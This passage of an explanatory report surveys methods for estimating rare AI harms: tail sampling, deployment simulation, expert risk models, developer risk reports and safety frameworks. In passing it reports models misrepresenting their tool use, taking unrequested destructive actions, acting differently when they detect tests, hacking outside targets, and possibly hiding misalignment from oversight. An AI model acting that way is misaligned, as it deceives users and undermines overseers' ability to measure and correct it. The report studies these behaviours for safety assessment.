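*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model answering a million queries a day would produce about one harmful output daily, even at a failure rate of one in a million.

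The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use and are independent, and if testers notice every failure. If an automated grader catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. If the three million trials are slight variations on 100 questions, they provide little evidence about how the system handles other questions.

Angell and colleagues show how much a small number of trials can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open, safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

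### Extrapolating from smaller samples

Angell and colleagues estimate such small probabilities with less computation by using importance sampling, an old statistical technique. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers much more often, collect answers from the copy, and weight each one to correct for the alteration. The weight is the original model's probability of giving that answer divided by the copy's probability of giving it.

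Suppose the copy answers harmfully one time in ten, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely from the original. Among 500 answers, about 50 will be harmful, and the estimate is

50 × (1 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 500 = 1 in 10,000

Ordinary sampling would find one harmful answer in 10,000 tries on average, and a stable estimate would take many more tries. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

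However, the result is a probability for one question. Innocent rewordings sometimes changed that probability by several orders of magnitude, so the overall rate depends heavily on what people ask and how they phrase it.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also vary the question. They reach a rare outcome through a series of less rare ones. To find out how often a model produces absurdly long answers, they might first find the prompts that give the longest tenth of answers, then search among similar prompts for the longest tenth of those, and so on. Each round multiplies the probability by a tenth, so six rounds would reach one in a million. The method produced estimates for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another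 model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially when the researchers used a different model's vocabulary. They warn that the figures do not show how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

Estimation also takes fewer trials if failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studied maths problems whose numbers can be changed and found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the errors. By sampling mostly from that set, the researchers measured error rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 with a relative standard error of about 1%. With ordinary sampling, the relative error is roughly 1 ÷ √(np) for n trials and an error rate of p, so the same precision at one in 10,000 would take 100 million trials. Harmful behaviour is harder to grade than maths answers, which anyone can check.

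Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know how bad the worst query will be once millions of people are using it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of their test queries would produce a given behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They measured how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries, and extended the trend to larger numbers of queries.

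The trend applies to the exponent of the probability. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, a developer who has never seen the behaviour could forecast that the worst of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

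When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of their forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. These results are good for an extrapolation, but a forecast that is too low by a factor of ten could put a system at a one-in-a-million limit when its actual risk is one in 100,000. A cautious developer would therefore need a forecast far below the limit. The forecasts also assume that users will make the same kinds of requests as the testers did.

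The benchmark *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) compares ways of generating realistic examples of a model's rare behaviours. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline that collects real examples by ordinary sampling and then trains the model on them. Because the baseline needs those real examples first, it presumably helps least where the behaviour is rarest.

### Simulating deployment

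All of this requires a realistic sample of what people will ask. OpenAI can get one from the people who used its previous model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then used automated graders to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate their forecasts had been.

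For GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many of the rates barely changed.

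The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If the limit had been ten per 100,000, the model would have passed on the forecast and then exceeded the limit after release. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and calculate that without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

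Better engineering would not solve the problem of very rare harms. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. New abilities add to the difficulty, because people may use a more capable model for things they never asked of the old one.

OpenAI also used the method on Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model imitating the responses of outside tools. A monitor rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

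| Model | Flags at level 3 or above | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (predecessor) | 73 | 0.135% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 0.063% |

The card's section on the simulation gives no observed rates to compare with these, so it does not show how accurate the forecast was. The number of flags could have been anywhere from about 24 to 48 by chance alone, so Astra's true rate under these conditions is somewhere between 0.04% and 0.09%.

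Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, zero flags in 54,218 tasks implies a rate below about one in 18,000. If staff ran 100,000 such tasks a day, there could still be up to about five flags a day.

A model may also behave differently in tasks it identifies as tests. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI found that excluding these cases changed the comparison between the two models little. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra for deception, found even higher rates of awareness in its own tests. Partly for this reason, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

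The card also reports an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not state whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Because the change in wording affected the rate this much, a limit on how often a model may take such actions would also have to specify the instructions.

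### Splitting the harm into steps

Many things have to happen between a flagged action and a catastrophe. Risk modellers try to account for them by splitting a harm into steps, estimating each step and multiplying the estimates. The nonprofit SaferAI has done this for cyberattacks and had experts convert scores on AI benchmarks into probabilities.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, models a criminal group that tricks its way into a large American company by email, installs malware, and steals data or demands a ransom. The model has six parts: the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the probabilities of three steps in the attack, and the damage from a success. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having worked, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

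The pilot covered only one of these probabilities, the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware. The researchers chose five puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark that records how quickly the fastest human team solved each task. The easiest took seven minutes and the hardest five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that puzzle were the hardest task their AI model could solve. Each expert made an estimate alone, discussed it in a group, and revised it, all within 15 minutes.

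| AI model available to the criminals | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Models of early 2025 | 30–35% |
| A model that can solve the benchmark's hardest tasks | 40–65% |

If nothing else in the scenario changed, early-2025 models would raise the expected damage by 20% to 40%, and a model at the top of the benchmark would raise it by 60% to 160%.

These figures come from very few people. Of 20 experts invited, seven answered all the questions, and the researchers left out two whose answers came from misreading the question. The researchers report "large divergence in opinion between experts". The 25% was also an estimate. Professional forecasters had made it for another study, and the experts saw it before giving their own answers.

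A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modeled nine kinds of attack using the same four kinds of factor as the pilot. The researchers first estimated the factors without AI, from threat intelligence and past cases, and then asked how AI with given benchmark scores would change them. A computer repeatedly drew values from the ranges the experts gave, producing a distribution of yearly damage rather than a single number.

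Nine human experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of the nine attack scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The AI available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The simulated experts tended to predict a smaller increase in risk than the humans did, and to be more certain, especially for more capable AI. So the estimates are least reliable for the powerful models, where deciding whether to release them would be hardest.

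Errors in the factors also multiply. If each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is typically uncertain by a factor of about nine. If all four are too low by a factor of three, for example because the experts overlooked the same problem, the true figure is 81 times the estimate.

Murray and colleagues do not yet recommend using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that the numbers are still worth publishing because they let experts see exactly where they disagree, which is harder with labels like "moderate" and "high". The NRC also uses expert judgment for parts of its reactor analyses, but nuclear engineers can often look up how frequently a pump or valve has failed. Nobody has comparable records for most of the steps in an AI catastrophe.

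### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Report is the company's periodic public assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. It is structured like a risk model but gives its estimates in words instead of numbers. The 186-page August 2026 edition covers the period up to July 15. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through its argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

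The most formal part concerns misalignment, where a model acts on its own in ways its developer would find clearly objectionable. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation. It then splits this by type of misalignment, and each type contributes

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

Some misalignment is already known. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of severe misalignment that might exist undetected. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones.

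| Type of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would Anthropic mitigate the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic concludes from these judgments that the risk is very low, but rates it "low" to allow for uncertainty. In separate claims, it also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and addresses whether its list of eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm is complete.

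As Mowshowitz observes, the equation is true by definition, so its result depends on the values put into it. Most of those values depend on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic's main evidence that severe misalignment is rare is that it has looked for it and found none. This is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden such misalignment, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first claim did.

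An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment, a one-in-ten chance that this would lead to a catastrophe, and a one-in-two chance that nobody would stop it. The risk is one in 20,000. Now suppose the first claim is false. Finding nothing is then much less reassuring, so the chance of misalignment might be one in 20 and the chance that nobody would stop it nine in ten. The risk becomes about one in 220, which is 90 times as high. If there is a 10% chance that the first claim is false, the overall risk is about one in 2,000, and about 90% of it comes from the case where the claim is false.

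Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now and "low" is a reasonable rating, but he disputes some of the values. He argues that if Anthropic had failed to detect pervasive misalignment, it probably would not have mitigated it either. He also doubts that the company would notice trouble as reliably as it assumes. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

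The ratings for the other risks are also in words. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated sabotage by its models, the forerunner of the misalignment category, as "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk that people would use its models to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from new types of weapon as "low", with substantial uncertainty. By August, according to a blog post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ratings for misalignment and automated research had both risen to "low", and the rating for known weapons had worsened but was no higher than "low". A reader cannot tell from these words whether a change from "very low" to "low" means that the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

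An outside reviewer can still check whether the evidence supports the stated conclusion. In May 2026, METR published a review of the February report's section on automated research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model, and METR objected to its sample size, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that models could greatly speed up AI research before they could fully automate it.

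METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's original evidence alone. A reader who compared only the two conclusions would therefore have missed how weak the published argument was. METR also had access to non-public material, so few other outsiders could have repeated the review.

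### The chance that the analysis is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that when an analysis produces a very small probability, the chance that the analysis is flawed can be far larger than that probability, which makes the estimate unreliable. They discussed the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the earth.

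The argument is a simple use of conditional probability. The true chance of harm is

P(harm) = P(harm if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of harm at one in ten million, comfortably below a limit of one in a million. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the chance of harm is one in 100. Then

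P(harm) ≈ 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000, ten times over the limit. Almost all of the risk comes from the second term. If the analysts refined their calculation and got one in ten billion, the total would hardly change. To meet the limit, they would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about one in 11,000.

Experts sometimes make serious mistakes about dangerous things. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected a yield of about six megatons and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

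A more recent example is Anthropic's February rating for known types of weapon, which relied partly on filters that block dangerous requests. In August, Anthropic disclosed that the filters had been off for contractors' exchanges for eleven months, and it downgraded the rating (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). So within six months, the company had found a significant flaw in one of its four assessments. If each assessment had a one-in-1,000 chance of such a flaw, the chance of finding one among four would be 0.4%. Four assessments are too few to calculate a rate, but one in 1,000 looks optimistic for a report of this kind.

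To claim that a system is below a limit of one in a million, a developer must believe that the chance its analysis is flawed, multiplied by the chance of harm if it is, is below one in a million. It should be able to say why, even though both numbers are guesses. Any particular figure can fairly be disputed. Nobody knows the chance of harm when an analysis is flawed, and a critic could block almost any activity by choosing a high one. Many flaws are also harmless or make the estimate too high.

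The argument also matters much less for higher limits. If an analysis puts the risk at 1%, a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw barely changes the overall risk, even if the flaw would make harm ten times more likely.

The best remedy is to have several arguments that don't share assumptions. If two analyses each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. METR's evidence about automated research added an independent argument of this kind, since it came from outside Anthropic's survey. But many of the claims in Anthropic's misalignment argument are not independent, because they would fail together if the models could hide what they were doing.

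### Which limits can anyone check today?

The 3/n rule gives a rough idea of what testing alone can establish.

| Limit | Clean record needed for 95% confidence | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | 3,000 conversations | Yes, if graders can recognize the behaviour |
| 1 in 100,000 conversations | 300,000 conversations | Yes, for a developer with realistic traffic |
| 1 in a million conversations | 3 million conversations | Only where trials are cheap and realistic |
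| 1% per year, for a catastrophe | About 300 years | Not by testing |
| 1 in 10,000 per year, for a catastrophe | About 30,000 years | Not by testing |

Developers can therefore check limits on common, recognizable misbehaviour now, and they could publish forecasts before release and observed rates afterwards. Outsiders can make a rougher check with public data. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecasting error rose from a factor of about 1.75 to 2.4.

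It is also easier to show that a system exceeds a limit than to show that it meets one. If OpenAI had promised that fewer than one in 10,000 tasks would lead to a level 3 action, Astra's simulation should have produced no more than about five flags. It produced 34, which would have been overwhelming evidence against the promise.

The record so far is little help in judging the probability of a catastrophe. People have used chatbots on a large scale for about four years without a global catastrophe. Taken alone, those four years rule out only an annual probability above 53%, and even that assumes the models have not become more dangerous in the meantime.

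Any claim to be below a limit on the probability of catastrophe must therefore rest on risk models and expert judgment. If independent reviewers reach similar answers by different routes, these can perhaps show that a risk is nearer to 0.1% than to 10%, but they cannot yet distinguish one in 100,000 from one in a million, because experts' estimates vary too much and the chance of a flawed analysis is too high. A developer that adopted the NRC's limit of one in two million per year today would have no credible way to show that it was complying.

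## Which AI developers state a number, and what do the others state?

No leading AI developer publishes a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest in 2025, when it set maximum rates for two kinds of bad answer from its Grok models. Its latest framework, which took effect on June 30, 2026, contains neither limit. The major developers now use words such as "acceptable", "sufficiently" and "low", and largely decide for themselves what those words mean.

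### What each framework requires

A developer can express its risk acceptance criterion as a measured rate, a verbal grade of risk, a capability threshold with required safeguards, or a weighing of risks against benefits. Some use more than one. The table below draws on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and xAI's June 2026 framework. The wording for OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), and the rules for Google DeepMind and Meta come from the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of eight companies.

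| Developer | Date of wording | Operative words | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The company explains whether risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | Verbal grade, weighed against benefits |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk" | Capability threshold with safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | No deployment past a critical capability level until the company has addressed the risks | Capability threshold with safeguards |
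| Meta | July 2025 | No release if a model gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe | Verbal grade, with benefits considered |
| xAI | June 2026 | Risks are "determined to be acceptable" | Overall judgment of residual risk |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Mitigations "effectively reduce potential harms" | Capability threshold with safeguards |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks" | Capability threshold with safeguards |

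Microsoft has since published a new edition, the February 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it expects to revise "significantly over time".

Chinese companies have mostly published nothing comparable. The twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China, and the Future of Life Institute found no framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The exception is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that wrote a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, and applied it to current models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as intolerable thresholds, beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment.

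The OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon rules rely mainly on an adverb and give no figure. Amazon offers "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors" as an example of what it means by "appropriately". That is closer to something a tester could measure, but it still needs a figure. An attack that works once in 20 attempts may not sound reliable, but a simple program can make 20 attempts in a few minutes.

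Meta's framework is more definite about what follows from a grade. Under it, Meta does not release a model graded "high" and stops developing one graded "critical". But a model is "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta counts only "net new" outcomes, which people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model first, Meta's model may no longer enable anything new. The rule would then permit more absolute risk than before, even though Meta had not changed it. Anthropic avoids this problem in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

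### xAI's measured rates

The framework xAI (2025) published last December had two numerical criteria for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted" queries about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

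Both criteria had an advantage over the wording in the table, because anyone with access to the model and the questions could check them. By the 3/n rule, a clean run of about 60 questions is enough to show a rate below one in 20. xAI could have set a much stricter limit and still tested it, since 3,000 clean trials are enough to show a rate below one in 1,000.

But, like Astra's refusal rate, the rate at which a model gives bad answers is not a probability of harm. It leaves out how much attackers already know, whether they can obtain materials, and how many of them there are. At a 5% answer rate, a thousand restricted queries a month would produce 50 answers, and a million would produce 50,000. xAI would have met its criterion in both cases.

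The rate also depends heavily on how persistent an attacker is. Suppose someone needs answers to ten restricted questions, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working. If the attacker asks each question once, the chance of getting all ten answers is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

With up to 45 attempts at each question, the chance of getting any one answer rises to about 90%, and the chance of getting all ten is

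0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The company might ban the account long before the 450th query, and the attempts may not be independent. If the model always answers the same 5% of questions and always refuses the rest, repeating a refused question achieves nothing. The risk then depends on which questions are in the 5%, which an average doesn't show.

Results vary just as much with the type of test. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model complied with 0% of harmful chat requests, to the nearest percentage point, and with 1% to 2% when users tried to trick it. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that a model carries out with software tools, it complied 30% of the time. This did not breach xAI's limit, which covered restricted biology and chemistry queries, while AgentHarm covers many other kinds of harm. Still, a reader who saw only the chat results would have greatly underestimated how often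 the model complies with harmful requests when it acts as an agent.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the website AI Lab Watch, called the thresholds "near-meaningless" and pointed out that xAI had not specified whether the one-in-20 limit applied when users were trying to get around the safeguards, the situation that matters most. The MASK criterion is even harder to defend, because a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would have passed, and a much lower rate still would not show how the model would behave if it had the chance to escape its developer's control. The Future of Life Institute similarly objected that xAI had not tied either figure to a specific threat scenario or to particular safeguards.

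In 2025, xAI promised to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. Instead, the 2026 framework has undefined "risk tiers", "appropriate safety margins" of unspecified size, and a final decision that reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI now commits to estimating the probability and severity of each risk, which is more relevant than a refusal rate, but it publishes no limit that outsiders can compare the estimates with. xAI still runs MASK, the old honesty test, and lists corrected results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), revised in August, but it no longer bases any decision under the framework on them.

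The old limits were poor measures of catastrophic risk, so losing them may not have made anyone less safe. But they were the only numerical criteria in the Future of Life Institute's comparison that outsiders could have used to catch a company breaking its own rule.

### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the rating was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the August change. The company also cited greater uncertainty, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

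Anthropic used one word for both the risk and its uncertainty about the risk, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the August change meant that it thought the risk had grown, that it trusted its own evidence less, or both. A number with a range could have separated these. For example, a change from "0.1%, and probably between 0.01% and 1%" to "0.1%, and probably between 0.001% and 10%" would show that the central estimate had stayed the same and the uncertainty had grown.

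Verbal grades can also hide changes in risk. In April, Anthropic believed that the risk had risen since February, but it kept the main grade at "very low". If "very low" covered everything from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the risk could grow almost a hundredfold without changing the grade, and then a tiny further increase would move it to the next grade.

Anthropic's policy does not define "low" or "very low" numerically, although Anthropic (2026) says on its website that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The closest the April update comes to a number is in describing the size of the harm. Anthropic prioritizes scenarios in which a model could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of later disasters, and a footnote gives the example of a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe. The footnote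 does not include a baseline likelihood, so the absolute increase is unclear. A 50% increase would add five percentage points to a baseline of 10%, but only 0.05 points to a baseline of 0.1%.

Other institutions that communicate uncertain judgments do define their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for up to 1%. US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%. Two groups of experts can mean different things by the same phrase, so each has to write its definition down. Neither scale was designed for catastrophes, and a 5% chance of one would horrify most people.

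The grades also have few fixed consequences. Anthropic's policy does not require it to stop or delay anything when a rating moves from "very low" to "low". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Stricter rules apply if Anthropic judges the absolute risk from the whole industry to be "high", a term the policy also leaves undefined, and relies on the argument that its own marginal contribution is smaller. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance.

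The policy also includes a stricter standard, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. For each dangerous capability, a developer should make "a strong argument" that, for example, individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Since rewriting the policy in February, Anthropic no longer commits to meeting this standard if its rivals do not. The standard would be easier to apply if the policy gave a number for "significantly". A rise from 1% to 1.5% is proportionally smaller than a rise from one in a million to two in a million, but it adds 5,000 times as much risk.

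### Greenblatt's 2%

The first version of the April update implied that Anthropic had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that he did not think Anthropic or anyone else had such a path if AI advanced as fast as Anthropic expected. By "low" he meant that the total existential risk imposed by Anthropic would be below 2%, as a reasonable evaluator would assess it in advance, and he saw no path with more than a 10% chance of achieving that.

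The 2% is therefore a level that Greenblatt expects Anthropic to exceed, and his own estimate must be higher. If the company has at most a 10% chance of staying below 2%, the average assessed risk is at least

0.9 × 2% = 1.8%

even if the risk in the successful cases is zero. He also thought it likely that Anthropic would not cause an existential catastrophe.

A 2% risk spread evenly over five years, the period in which Anthropic expects to build very powerful AI, is about one in 250 per year. That is 40 times the upper limit British regulators set on the risk to a member of the public, and about 8,000 times the NRC's limit on the risk of prompt death. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 2% risk would mean more than 160 million expected deaths.

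Anthropic's "very low" rating covered a model that already existed, whereas Greenblatt was estimating the total risk from everything Anthropic might build on the way to far more powerful systems, so both could be right. Within three days, Anthropic had narrowed its sentence to claim only a path to "significant improvement" on the kinds of misalignment it had identified in Mythos Preview.

This exchange is good evidence that numbers are useful, whether or not Greenblatt's is accurate. His claim rests on his own judgment, and he offered no calculation that others could check. But because he put a number on "low", Anthropic and its readers could see what he was disputing. If he had written only that the risk would not be low, Anthropic could have replied that it would be, and neither side would have learned whether they disagreed about the size of the risk or the meaning of "low".

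### Why developers avoid numbers

Developers that don't state a number most often say that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. The Frontier Model Forum says that estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that the existing numbers often come from consulting experts instead of from failure records. xAI likewise says it finds it difficult to predict "occurrence probabilities" for particular loss-of-control scenarios.

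Anthropic's experience partly supports this argument. Its first policy required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power could reach a dangerous level. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic still uses numbers where it thinks it can measure something. One of its thresholds for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which would turn a normal year's ninefold increase in effective scale into an 81-fold one. Anthropic admitted in July that even this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has revised the definition more than once.

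Poor estimates are a good reason not to let a single number decide a release, but a much weaker reason not to publish the estimate. A developer that rates a risk as "low" has already judged its probability, and that judgment rests on the same evidence whether or not the developer gives a figure. If its experts think the risk is between one in 100 and one in 100,000, the developer can publish that range.

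A related worry is that readers may treat 0.3% as a measurement when it is closer to a guess, and that journalists may repeat it without the caveats. This does happen, but a wide range or a round figure would reduce the problem. Vague words also mislead, because a reader who takes "very low" to mean one in a million may be much more reassured than the company intended.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that companies should not decide alone what balance of risks and benefits is acceptable, because the answer depends on public values and requires "inclusive public discourse". That is a good reason not to let a developer's number become the final standard. But the public can hardly discuss a level of risk that companies do not disclose, and in the meantime companies still decide what is acceptable each time they release a model.

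Legal exposure is probably another reason some developers don't state a number, though companies have little incentive to say so. If a developer published a limit of 0.1% per year for an attack that kills thousands of people, and such an attack happened, the victims' lawyers could tell a jury that the company had knowingly accepted the risk. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies for having weighed the cost of safety against lives, even though society presumably wants companies to think about risks before taking them.

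Vague wording may not protect a company much, because a court could order the company to hand over its internal estimates, and a jury might be just as angry to learn that the company had never made any. A limit set by a regulator would help more, because a company could then show that it had met a public standard, although that is not always a complete defence. Without such a limit, the first developer to publish a number takes on a legal risk that its competitors avoid, which may explain why no developer has published one.

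### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the most detailed scores. It assessed twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks defined a quantitative risk tolerance.

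The Future of Life Institute instead compared the frameworks with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, without scoring them. Companies that sign the code are expected to define and justify "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk. The institute found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it chose its capability thresholds. Anthropic had written that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons, and that it shared a more specific list of worrying capabilities only with selected organizations. Keeping such a list secret is reasonable because it could guide an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to an acceptable probability of harm, which would be of no use to an attacker.

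These assessments measure how clearly a company describes its rules, not whether the rules are good. xAI was the only company in the institute's comparison with quantitative thresholds for acceptable risk, but its limit on dishonesty would have allowed a model to lie almost half the time. A company with no numbers in its framework could still make careful decisions. Both assessments are now partly out of date, because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and xAI has removed its figures. xAI's new framework cites the EU code repeatedly but no longer contains the measurable thresholds that the code calls for.

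## What limits do AI laws set, and have they been relaxed?

No major AI law sets a binding limit on the probability of harm. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles come closest. They give a figure in a footnote, but manufacturers may use their own figure instead. Laws on general-purpose AI mostly let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable and require it to explain or follow that decision. Since 2024, lawmakers have dropped, weakened or postponed several stricter rules. Companies lobbied for most of these changes, but there were good reasons for some of them.

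### Driverless vehicles

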